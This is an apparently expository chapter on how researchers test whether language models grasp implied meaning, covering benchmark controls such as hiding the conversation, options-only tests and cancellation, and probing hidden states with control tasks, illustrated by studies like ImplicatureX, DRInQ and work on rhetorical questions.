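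The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores because they are the opposite of those in the Korean study. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish look, for the volume to come down. People took this as a request to turn it down, but a model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Both times the model went beyond the literal wording but gave one detail too much weight. GPT-5 did worse than people on DRInQ, where four of the five options are indirect readings, yet it kept too close to the literal meaning when Morosi and colleagues asked it what was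 true. Whether a strong model reads too much or too little into a remark seems to depend partly on which kind of reading the test encourages.

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Scores on the same yes/no items rose from 58% to 82% between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so older models' results are a poor guide to how the new ones would score.

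## Checking whether wording or prior belief explains a correct answer

A model can get an implicature item right without working out what the speaker meant. The answer may be likely in advance, so that a model shown nothing would still guess "no fingerprints". The model may rely on trigger words, answering "no" whenever "gloves" and "fingerprints" occur together. Or the answer may be predictable from the options alone, for example because the same answer is right on every item.

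Each shortcut has its own control. The researcher measures prior belief by hiding the conversation and asking the model whether the conclusion is true. To test whether the model is reacting to a particular word, she keeps the word and changes what the speaker implies, as in "I wore gloves, but they tore". To test whether the options give away the answer, she shows the model only the options and checks whether it does better than chance.

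### ImplicatureX and its controls

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, used the first two controls on a single dataset. Their ImplicatureX, released in July 2026, has 271 items. Each contains an utterance, a belief that the utterance implies, and a further remark that cancels the belief. There are four types:

- 46 scalar implicatures, all with "some", from recorded telephone calls. "Some places nail them for tax" implies that not all places do.
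- 31 implicatures from *Wall Street Journal* articles. One article mentions extensive research on the Fuji apple and new strains that age as well as Granny apples, implying that Fuji apples now last as long.
- 144 synthetic dialogues, mostly a question and an indirect reply, from earlier test sets.
- 50 natural dialogues from the same telephone recordings. In one, "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker's household plays golf near home.

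In the natural dialogues, the speakers cancelled the implicature themselves. For instance, the speaker follows the golf remark with "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues added the cancelling remarks for the other types. Two linguists judged a first batch of items and agreed 85% of the time on whether the implicature was plausible. One of them then checked the rest, which led to 18 new implicatures, 27 new cancellations and the removal of seven items.

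The model receives the conversation and the belief, and must label this interpretation as true or false. For open models, the researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the options. OpenAI doesn't release these probabilities for its models, so the researchers sample ten answers and count how many are "true".

In one item, Bo asks Aya, "Do you need help with anything?" Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Aya implies that Bo can help by buying drinks for Cai.

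| Condition | What the model sees besides the belief | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Nothing | "True" is more probable than "false" |
| Recognition | Bo's question and Aya's reply | "True" is more probable than "false" |
| Cancelling | The same, plus "Though they must be done by now." | "True" becomes less probable |
| Explicit denial | The same, plus a remark that Aya isn't saying Bo could help that way | "True" becomes less probable |
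| Strengthening | The same, plus "Maybe go over and ask them?" | "True" becomes more probable |
| Irrelevant | The same, plus "Thankfully, I submitted before my laptop broke." | The more probable answer stays the same |

A further score, belief update, requires the model both to recognise the implicature and to lower its probability after the cancelling remark.

### What models answer when they see no conversation

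The next table gives the share of implied beliefs that a model judged true. The first number in each cell is for beliefs presented with the conversation, and the second is for beliefs presented alone.

| | "Some" | News text | Synthetic dialogue | Natural dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.92 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.58 |
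| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| People | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Four of these models scored perfectly on "some" without seeing the utterance. Few things are true of all places, so "some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is a likely answer even without the utterance. A perfect score with the utterance is therefore almost no evidence that a model can infer "not all".

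The best evidence that a model used the conversation comes from GPT-5.4 Thinking (GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning switched on). On synthetic dialogue, it accepted 44% of the beliefs without the conversation and 81% with it, compared with 91% for people.

Prior belief cannot fully explain the other models' answers. Gemma 3 4B answered "true" for every belief from the synthetic dialogues when it was given no dialogue, but for only 71% when it was given one. It had no prior information about Cai's drinks, so it probably tends to answer "true" when it has little to go on, and "true" is always the right answer in this test. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the opposite bias. Without its thinking mode, it answered "false" to everything. It therefore scored zero on recognition, but 100% on the irrelevant remarks because its answer never changed. Adding beliefs that the speaker did not imply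 would have revealed both biases.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report a best score of only 0.60 on natural dialogue, from Llama 3.3 70B, but that comparison covers only the largest and newest models of each family. In their full results, the much smaller Qwen 3 4B scored 0.78, the same as people. This does not establish that Qwen understands telephone calls as well as people do, because it scored only 0.59 on the synthetic dialogues, which people found easier.

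### When the options give the answer away

The simplest kind of leak is an answer key in which "true" is always right. Multiple-choice options can also leak the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding faulty test items, describes a question whose right answer is "soda can" and whose other options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model can pick "soda can" without seeing the question because it is the only drink.

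Language models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three widely used knowledge tests, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a school science test on which random guessing would score about 25%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even DeBERTa, a small, older model, learned usable shortcuts when trained on the options alone.

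A model that beats chance without seeing the question may have worked out what the question was, so its success does not prove that the item is faulty. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When a model tried to reconstruct the question on ARC, it had the right question in 83% of the cases where it then answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered wrongly. The same strategy could work on the multiple-choice version of the gloves exchange in the previous section. Its options mention both fingerprints and gloves, so a good reader could rebuild the exchange and infer the answer. The toolkit in *BenchMarker* therefore flags an item only if models choose the right option without the question and also fail to guess what the question was.

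Faulty items are often easy to repair. One item discussed by Balepur and colleagues asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the answer from the options alone.

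Implicature items can have wrong options that are easy to rule out, even when nothing in the item directly gives away the answer. In one item that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The options are that the performance was dull, that Alex sang a song, that Betsy likes talent shows, and that she is in love with Alex. Only the first describes how the performance went, so a model could choose it by matching the options to the question, without using Betsy's reply.

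### Cancellation as a test

Cancellation is a stronger test because the original utterance stays the same while its implied meaning changes. A model that reacts only to the word "gloves" should give the same answer even after the text adds that the gloves tore.

In natural dialogue, people lowered their ratings after the cancelling remark in 92% of items. Qwen 3 32B in thinking mode lowered its probability in 84%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did so in only 36%. The belief-update scores, which also require recognising the implicature first, were 0.72 for people, 0.40 for Qwen and 0.34 for GPT.

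Qwen's low score comes almost entirely from the implicatures it didn't recognise. I calculated the counts here from the published shares of 50 items. Qwen recognised 21 implicatures and lowered its probability for 20 of them after the cancellation, while people recognised 39 and lowered their ratings for 36. Once Qwen had recognised an implicature, it responded to the cancellation at least as reliably as people did.

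GPT's low score probably has more to do with how it was measured. If all ten sampled answers are "false" before the cancelling remark, the share of "true" answers is already zero and cannot fall. Even when the speaker explicitly denied the implied belief, GPT-5.4 Thinking's score rose only to 50%. The model is unlikely to have missed half of such plain denials. It had accepted only 44% of the beliefs to begin with, so in many cases the share of "true" answers probably had no room to fall.

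The measure is too generous for open models. Any fall in probability counts, even from 0.90 to 0.89, so a model whose probabilities changed at random would score about 50%. Llama 3.3 70B's 60% on natural dialogue is not far above that. A useful baseline would be how often an irrelevant remark lowers the probability, but the published score for irrelevant remarks measures whether the model's preferred answer stays the same.

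This difference also weakens the conclusion that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. GPT-5.4 Thinking kept its answer after 96% of the irrelevant remarks and raised its probability after 32% of the strengthening ones. But a model keeps its answer as long as its probability stays on the same side of 0.5, whereas it passes the strengthening test only if the probability rises, which is impossible if all ten samples were already "true".

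Korde and Resnik propose a version of the test that doesn't ask the model a question. The researcher takes a direct answer about leaving fingerprints ("No, I left none") and an indirect one ("I wore gloves"), adds "but I did leave some" to each, and measures the probability the model assigns to the addition. The addition contradicts the direct answer, so it should be very improbable there. It should be more probable after the indirect answer, where it only cancels an implicature. Korde and Resnik did not run the test because the developers of the leading models withhold the necessary probabilities, but researchers could run it on open models. They would also need to compare "I wore gloves" with a reply that implies nothing about fingerprints, because even a model that missed the implicature would assign the addition a higher probability after "I wore gloves" than after a flat no. If the model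 represents the implicature, the addition should be less probable after "I wore gloves" than after the neutral reply.

### Whether people and models took the same test

ImplicatureX scores people and models differently. Ninety people rated how likely each belief was, from 1 to 7. The researchers converted each person's ratings into distances from that person's average, and counted an implicature as recognised if the mean converted rating was above zero. Half of the test items each person rated included the cancelling remark, which pulled the averages down. A rating of 4, the midpoint of the scale, would therefore count towards recognition if the rater's average was 3.8. A model that gave "true" and "false" equal probability would fail, because it passes only if "true" is more probable.

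People also practised on six examples first, and the program told them to try again if they rated an uncancelled implicature low or a cancelled one high. The models' prompt contained no examples. The design worked against people in one way, because nobody rated the same item both with and without its cancellation. The human cancellation score therefore compares two groups of five raters, which adds noise, whereas each model's score compares the model with itself.

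An easy way to make the comparison fairer is to score each model's probabilities relative to its own average over cancelled and uncancelled items. This would probably help cautious models such as GPT-5.4, and it would stop Gemma from benefiting from a general bias towards "true".

The scores on natural dialogues are also imprecise because there are only 50 items. A score of 0.60 is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 72%, and 0.78 with a rate of about 65% to 87%. The gap between people and GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 0.44, is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may arise because the model reasonably rejects weak inferences. For example, living close to a golf course is fairly weak evidence that someone plays golf there, and people themselves recognised fewer of the natural implicatures than of any other type.

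### Trigger words

"Some" implies "not all" so regularly that a model could learn this as part of the word's meaning. One way to check for this is to test many pairs of weaker and stronger words. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but much less readily infer "not hot" from "warm". A model that has only learned that a weaker word rules out a stronger one will draw both inferences equally readily.

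Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by placing each of 60 word pairs in 100 sentences. The models, from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families, were small and already old. Their responses varied gradually from pair to pair, as people's do, but only under some ways of asking. They also drew the inference more often when choosing between two sentences than when judging one at a time. But in the two-sentence format the implicature was option 1 and its opposite was option 2, so a model that tended to answer "1" would have scored just as well.

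Longer reasoning can affect inferences triggered by particular words differently from inferences that depend on context. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied how long reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, worked before answering. One item asks whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, longer reasoning made this reading of "some", or the matching reading of "or" as "not both", less common. GPT-5 drew the "not all" inference about 21 percentage points less often at its highest effort setting than at its lowest. Understanding of indirect answers mostly held steady or improved, and Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on one large set of them.

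Kou and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it answer. It gave the "not all" reading 36% of the time before any reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% at the end. The model could derive the implicature and did so early, but its later reasoning led it to the literal reading, typically on the ground that "some" is logically compatible with "all".

Because the implied reading in such items is the "yes" answer, Kou and colleagues repeated the test with a three-way choice that didn't include yes or no. The shift towards literal readings appeared in 21 of 24 models. With more thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew the "not all" inference 21 points more often in the yes/no format but 5 points less often in the three-way format, so a score from either format alone would have been misleading.

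The same thing probably happened in ImplicatureX. When thinking was switched on, Qwen 3 14B's recognition of "not all" fell from 0.89 to 0.59, while its response to cancellation rose from 0.67 to 0.98. If only recognition were scored, the model would seem to have become worse at understanding speakers.

### Surface features in metaphor tests

A model can also answer correctly because two sentences have similar wording, without understanding them. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven models on five sets of sentence pairs containing metaphors. The models had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. For instance, "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant" follows from "Her mind is a steel trap." They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. If the metaphors made the task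 hard, the literal versions should have been easier.

The strongest models mostly did worse on the rewritten pairs. Qwen2.5-72B, the best overall, scored lower on all five sets, falling from 95% to 88% on IMPLI. In most of the original sets, one sentence in each pair was made by changing only a few words of the other. On IMPLI, turning one sentence into the other took about 12 single-character changes on average before the rewriting and 35 after it. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that models depend more on word overlap and sentence length than on whether a text contains metaphors.

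Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the rewriting changed more than the overlap. In one pair, Command R+ turned Chanel's "muse" into a model who worked for the company. It no longer followed that she was Chanel's muse, but Qwen was marked wrong for saying so. Some rewrites added new metaphors. Accuracy also didn't consistently rise with overlap across the five sets. The set made from ordinary text had by far the least similar sentences, yet Qwen scored 90% on it, higher than on two of the others. On Fig-QA, the largest set, Llama 3 8B improved from 76% to 82% with the literal versions, although the overlap was lower. A cleaner experiment would vary the overlap while keeping the meaning the same.

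### Keeping the words and changing the situation

DRInQ, introduced in the previous section, rules out trigger words by changing the situation while keeping the question the same. A father who sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming means that she should stop and do it, but a panicked student who asks her classmates the same question means that she hasn't done hers.

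To build the items, Arai and Ren chose 30 everyday questions and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. They then gave the model purposes such as scolding, promising or inviting. For each purpose that suited a question, GPT-4o wrote situations and the comment the speaker would be implying.

A model could still infer the answer from the situation alone. A timid guest who speaks to a host beside an open, drafty window probably wants the window closed, whatever she says. Showing models the situation and the options but not the question would reveal how many items they can answer without it.

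Arai and Ren also conclude that models can write plausible situations with implied meanings but often fail to recover such meanings when reading. Human raters found that GPT-4o's situations suited the given purpose and made sense about as well as situations written by people, but the raters were more likely to infer the intended comment from the human-written ones. When GPT-4o had to infer implied meanings itself, it answered only 62% of the 400 hardest items correctly.

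That comparison is uneven because the hardest items include many that GPT-4o wrote badly. Human readers chose the intended meaning in only 27% of the hard cases, compared with 94% of the others. In an ordinary sample, readers chose the intended meaning 81% of the time, and GPT-4o picked the readers' choice on 82% of the full set. By these figures, GPT-4o conveyed implied meanings about as well as it recovered them.

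### When two studies disagree

Even a well-designed test can give misleading scores if its prompts or labels are wrong. Korde and Resnik found the wrong labels and the faulty prompts described in the previous section only because they investigated why their Cohere model did much better than the one Ruis and colleagues had tested. They could easily have missed these errors, since the obvious explanation was that their model was newer.

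To remove the problem, they then made models answer in a fixed format, with one field that could only be true or false. This made every answer readable, but the scores still depended on the field's name. GPT-4o averaged 80% when the field was called "answer_is_yes" and 70% when it was called "implicature_value".

The quality of the data was also doubtful. The first dialogues, collected from online workers, were discarded as too poor and replaced with dialogues from films and exams, which linguistics students labelled. The exam questions came with official answers, but the film labels relied only on the students' judgment. The BIG-bench version drops more than half of the items, partly to remove errors, so it is cleaner but much smaller.

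### A checklist for benchmark claims

1. Hide the conversation and run the test again. Only the improvement over that score can count as evidence that the model used what the speaker said.
2. Show the model only the options. If it beats guessing, read its reasoning to see whether it reconstructed the question or spotted an odd one out.
3. Work out what a model would score by always giving the same answer.
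4. Look for items in which the same words imply something else, or in which a later remark cancels the implicature.
5. Check that people and models had the same instructions, practice and scoring rule.
6. Count the items. With 50 of them, a difference of ten points means little.
7. Read twenty items and the model's raw answers to them before believing any average.

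## Reading implied meaning from hidden states

A benchmark can pass every check on this list and still measure only a model's answers. To find out whether the hidden states encode what a speaker implied, researchers use simple classifiers called probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. It is often easy to get a high score from a probe but hard to determine what produced it.

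### From matched inputs to a tested probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that predicts whether a reply implies yes or no. She first writes exchanges that differ in the implied answer and in as little else as possible. Two questions and two replies are enough to start. The table gives the implied answer for each combination.

| | "I wore gloves" | "I forgot my gloves" |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you leave fingerprints?" | No | Yes |
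| "Did you protect your hands?" | Yes | No |

Each question and each reply appears with the label "yes" as often as with "no," so neither predicts the label by itself. She then rewords the questions and replies in many ways, because a probe trained on four exchanges would learn only those four.

Next she runs the model on every exchange and saves the hidden state of one token at each layer. The token must come at the end of the reply or later so that its hidden state can reflect the whole reply. The last token of the input is a common choice. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) found a good token by swapping hidden states between sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". The full stop's hidden state strongly influenced whether the model called the sentence literal or metaphorical. When they plotted the full stop's hidden states in two dimensions, a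 straight line separated the two kinds of sentence.

The best layer differs between models and properties, so researchers usually train a probe at every layer. They should choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. Otherwise, in a model with 80 layers, the reported score is the highest of 80 and may be high partly by chance.

The simplest probe is a *difference-of-means direction*. The researcher averages the hidden states for exchanges that imply no (μ₊), averages those for exchanges that imply yes (μ₋), and subtracts:

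*w* = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new hidden state *h* is *w* · *h*, the sum of the numbers in *h* weighted by those in *w*. A higher score points to an implied no.

A *logistic probe* learns its weights by trial and error, and turns the score into a probability:

P(no | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this sum over the training examples as small as possible:

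Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*))) + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 if example *i* implies "no" and −1 if it implies "yes". The first term grows when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, while the training set may have only a few hundred examples.

The two methods can produce different directions from the same data. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and both rise with the length of the exchange. The first is also higher on average when the reply implies "no", while the second has the same average either way. The difference of means gives the second number no weight, but the logistic probe gives it a negative weight, which cancels the effect of length and leaves a clearer signal.

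Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new wordings. She has to hold out whole phrasings from training, because if the same question appears in both the training and the test exchanges, the probe can succeed by matching the phrase.

### What the controls rule out

A flexible probe can learn almost any labelling of its training data, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this on ELMo, an early language model, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang also assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points, which they call the probe's *selectivity*. A more complex probe, a small neural network,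 scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because this probe could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, its high score on the real tags was poor evidence about ELMo.

Random word tags suit properties of individual words, but for a property of a whole message, the researcher can shuffle the labels among the examples instead. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new examples. If it does better, information is leaking from the training set into the test set. The chance level depends on the task. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), shuffled-label probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50% on a task with two answers, but the corresponding baseline on another task was about 18%.

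A plain shuffle also breaks any accidental link between the labels and something irrelevant, such as length, so it cannot show whether the real probe relied on that link. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning could partly predict success, so the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. This preserved the link between position and the labels, and all 50 of their main probes still beat the control.

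Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained a probe to detect whether people who share their work want praise or criticism, and used several controls for wording. Both messages in a pair ended with identical text, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.", so the final token itself could not reveal the label. This control is limited because attention carries forward information from the earlier words, which differed. Kwon therefore also wrote eight phrasings of each wish and tested the probe on phrasings left out of training.

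A *bag-of-words baseline*, a classifier that receives the words in a message but not their order, scored 48% on the left-out phrasings, so shared words were no help. When Kwon deliberately used wording that revealed the label, the probe scored 100% at every layer. Without those clues, it scored 74% at layer 6 and reached 100% only deeper in the model. The best of ten shuffled-label runs scored 61% at one layer, so a real probe needs to beat 61%, not just 50%.

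Even when a bag-of-words baseline scores at chance, a probe may be detecting only that phrases have similar meanings. "Be blunt" and "don't hold back" have no words in common but mean much the same, and hidden states encode such similarities. A probe trained on one phrase could recognise the other without the model having worked out anything the sender left unsaid. To check for this, the researcher needs a *sentence-embedding baseline*, which is the same classifier trained on the output of an embedding model. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Kwon compared the probe only with word counts.

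Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, ran both baselines. Their probes predicted whether a request to an assistant needed outside information, whether it needed processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change something in the world. On 920 test requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the bag-of-words classifier and 84.1% for the embedding classifier. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which seems to require checking a live inventory, but the request itself gives the number. On these requests, the probes fell to 60.5%, and the two baselines to 38.6% and 37.3%. The text alone was thus enough to get most of the high score on ordinary requests, and the misleading requests are better evidence that the hidden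 states contained more.

Choo and colleagues labelled each request by its literal verbs, so their results are not evidence about implied requests. They counted "Find a hotel" as changing nothing, even if the user obviously meant to book one.

A sentence-embedding baseline can also be too strict. An embedding model is a language model and may capture some implied meaning, so a probe that only matches its performance may still be detecting implied meaning in the hidden states.

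Another control is to train a probe on one dataset and test it on a second that other people collected from a different source. Topics and labelling habits peculiar to the first dataset should not help on the second, so a probe that still works relies on something the two datasets share. A study of rhetorical questions shows that what they share need not be a single property.

### Rhetorical questions in two large models

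A rhetorical question is phrased as a request for information, but the speaker uses it to make a point. "Who would ever agree with this?" usually implies that nobody would. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference between rhetorical and information-seeking questions in the hidden states of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

Yao and colleagues used two existing datasets of real posts. One has 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet that came before it, and 47% of them are rhetorical. The other has 971 questions from Reddit, each inside its paragraph, and 63% are rhetorical. They reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers that preserve most of the variation between examples. They then computed a difference-of-means direction and trained two similar classifiers with different training objectives, a logistic probe and a linear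 support vector machine. Hidden states from the last token gave more stable results than an average over all tokens.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen rhetorical question above a randomly chosen informational one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cutoff score the researcher chooses to separate the two classes.

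Within each dataset, the probes separated the two kinds of question well. The trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and the difference of means reached about 0.8 in the deeper layers. When Yao and colleagues applied the Reddit directions to the Twitter questions, and the Twitter directions to the Reddit questions, AUROC dropped only modestly, to around 0.7 to 0.8. This transfer does not establish that the models use a single direction for rhetorical questions in both datasets.

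The rankings contradict that conclusion. For each dataset, Yao and colleagues listed the 20% of questions that scored highest on the dataset's own direction and the 20% that scored highest on the transferred one. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists give 1, and two random lists of this size would give about 0.11. The index was often below 0.2, so in those cases the lists shared less than a third of their questions.

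| | Difference of means and trained probe, same dataset | Own direction and transferred direction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the directions (0 = unrelated, 1 = identical) | About 0.5 on Reddit, mostly below 0.7 on Twitter | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Correlation of the full rankings | About 0.6 to 0.8 | Moderate, often near 0.5 or lower in deep layers |
| Overlap of the most rhetorical 20% | About 0.25 | Often below 0.2 |
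| Overlap of the least rhetorical 20% | About 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

### How equally accurate probes can track different things

Yao and colleagues ranked the Reddit passages by two difference-of-means directions from layer 48 of Qwen3-32B to see how the directions differed. On the direction computed from Reddit, the passages that tended to rank highest were those in which rhetorical questions link the steps of a long argument. In the top-ranked passage, the writer doubts that humans are as great as they think, asks "Who but us cares?" and "But what does it accomplish?", and builds the next step of the argument on each question.

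The direction computed from Twitter ranked passages with question syntax highly, even where the question had little to do with the rest of the passage. Its top passage is legal advice that ends with a joke in question form. Another of its top three is a short post about the hills of the Baltic states that opens with "Wait, what?" The Reddit direction ranked that post 237th. The other passage in the top three is an apparently sincere question about why someone would seek visitation rights, which the dataset labels informational.

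Two such directions can be equally accurate yet flag mostly different questions. Suppose that, of 100 rhetorical questions, 60 belong to a sustained argument, 60 have syntax typical of rhetorical questions, and only 20 have both. Each cue also occurs in 10 of 100 informational questions, with no overlap between the two sets of 10. A probe that tracked only the argument and one that tracked only the syntax would each flag 70 questions and have an AUROC of 0.75. But they would agree on only 20 of the 120 questions that either flagged, a Jaccard index of 0.17.

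The evidence that the two directions differ is stronger than the evidence about what each one tracks, which consists of a few passages and a comparison of lengths. The top 1% of passages averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, which fits the Reddit direction tracking longer arguments. But the average Reddit passage has only about 59 tokens, so both directions favour long passages and may partly track length. Shuffling the labels among passages of similar length would show how much length contributes to the AUROC. Yao and colleagues compared their probes with one another but not with a bag-of-words or sentence-embedding classifier, so wording may also account for some of the separation.

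Using the last token creates a further problem on Reddit, where the paragraph may continue after the question. For example, the writer who asked what human self-regard accomplishes immediately answers "Nothing". The hidden state at the end of the paragraph can include that answer, so a probe may have learned to detect questions that the writer then answers. This would help explain why averaging over only the question's tokens often worked less well on Reddit than using the last token.

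Because the probes' rankings overlapped less at the top than at the bottom, Yao and colleagues infer that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. On Reddit, the mix of questions could produce much of this difference. If two probes separated the classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class at random, then with 63% of questions rhetorical, the Jaccard index would be about 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom, close to what Yao and colleagues found in transfer. On Twitter, however, the same calculation gives slightly more overlap at the top, yet the rankings of probes trained on the same Twitter data still overlapped less there. The inference may well be right, but noise could also lower the overlap, since the Reddit training set has only 384 questions. Training one kind of probe on two random halves of a dataset would show how much disagreement noise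 alone produces.

### Comparing how people and models relate figurative sentences

Researchers can also compare people and models without training a classifier, using *representational similarity analysis*. They compute the distance between every pair of items for people, do the same for a model, and correlate the two lists of distances. If people treat "break a leg" as closer to "hit the sack" than to "the dog is outside", a model with similarly structured representations should too.

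*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 240 sentences. The sentences were conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or Gen Z slang, and half were altered versions that lacked the defining feature, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Four models and 211 students rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. This gave each sentence a profile of 40 ratings, and the distances between profiles formed the similarity structure. The models did the task twice, with slightly different prompts. The table gives the models' overall correlations with people.

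| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Structure, first prompt | Structure, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that models can rate language much as people do while representing it differently, particularly idioms and slang. Larger Gemma models did not consistently match people more closely. The largest model's similarity structure matched people's better on sarcasm and slang, but the match on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series.

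"Representing" is a misleading word for this result, because the profiles consist of ratings and the study did not examine hidden states. Llama's correlation for structure fell from 0.49 to 0.19 under the second prompt, which added instructions to stay between 1 and 10 and to justify the rating in a sentence. Because those instructions came after the sentence to be rated, the hidden states for the sentence's own tokens should have been practically the same under both prompts, even though the structure of the ratings changed.

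It is also unclear how high the models could have scored. Bollepally and colleagues set an upper limit by comparing two halves of the human group, but they report the halves' agreement in structure as 0.95 to 1.00 for the first prompt and 0.75 to 0.85 when discussing the second, even though only the models' prompt had changed. The study is best read as a more detailed test of the models' answers. It suggests that a model can come fairly close to people's ratings and still differ from people in which sentences it treats as alike.

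A model's answers can reveal something about its hidden states, but how much depends on the task. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 5,000 nouns and compared the word similarities derived from their answers with those in their hidden states. The match was substantially closer when the models picked the two most related words from a list of 16 than when they freely named associated words. Neither task resembles rating a sarcastic remark, so the result does not show what the figurative profiles reveal about hidden states.

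### Why decodable does not mean used

If a probe passes all the controls, a simple calculation can recover the implied meaning from the model's hidden states, at least for texts like those in the test. But the model may never carry out that calculation or anything like it. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe after the model, so the probe's success does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the same information.

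Hidden states contain a lot of information that a model doesn't need. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states. Probes can also recover a good deal about the input from the hidden states of untrained networks with random weights. Likewise, a model's hidden states might encode "she means she left no prints" without the model using that information to rank the detective's laboratory tests.

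A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be encoded at another token or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

Comparing a probe with the model's own answers is inconclusive. When Choo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the 920 requests itself, it got all three labels right 68% of the time, 26 points below the probes. The model may hold information that it fails to express. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests and the prompt contained only four, so the gap may instead be due to the probes' having many more examples of an unfamiliar set of categories.

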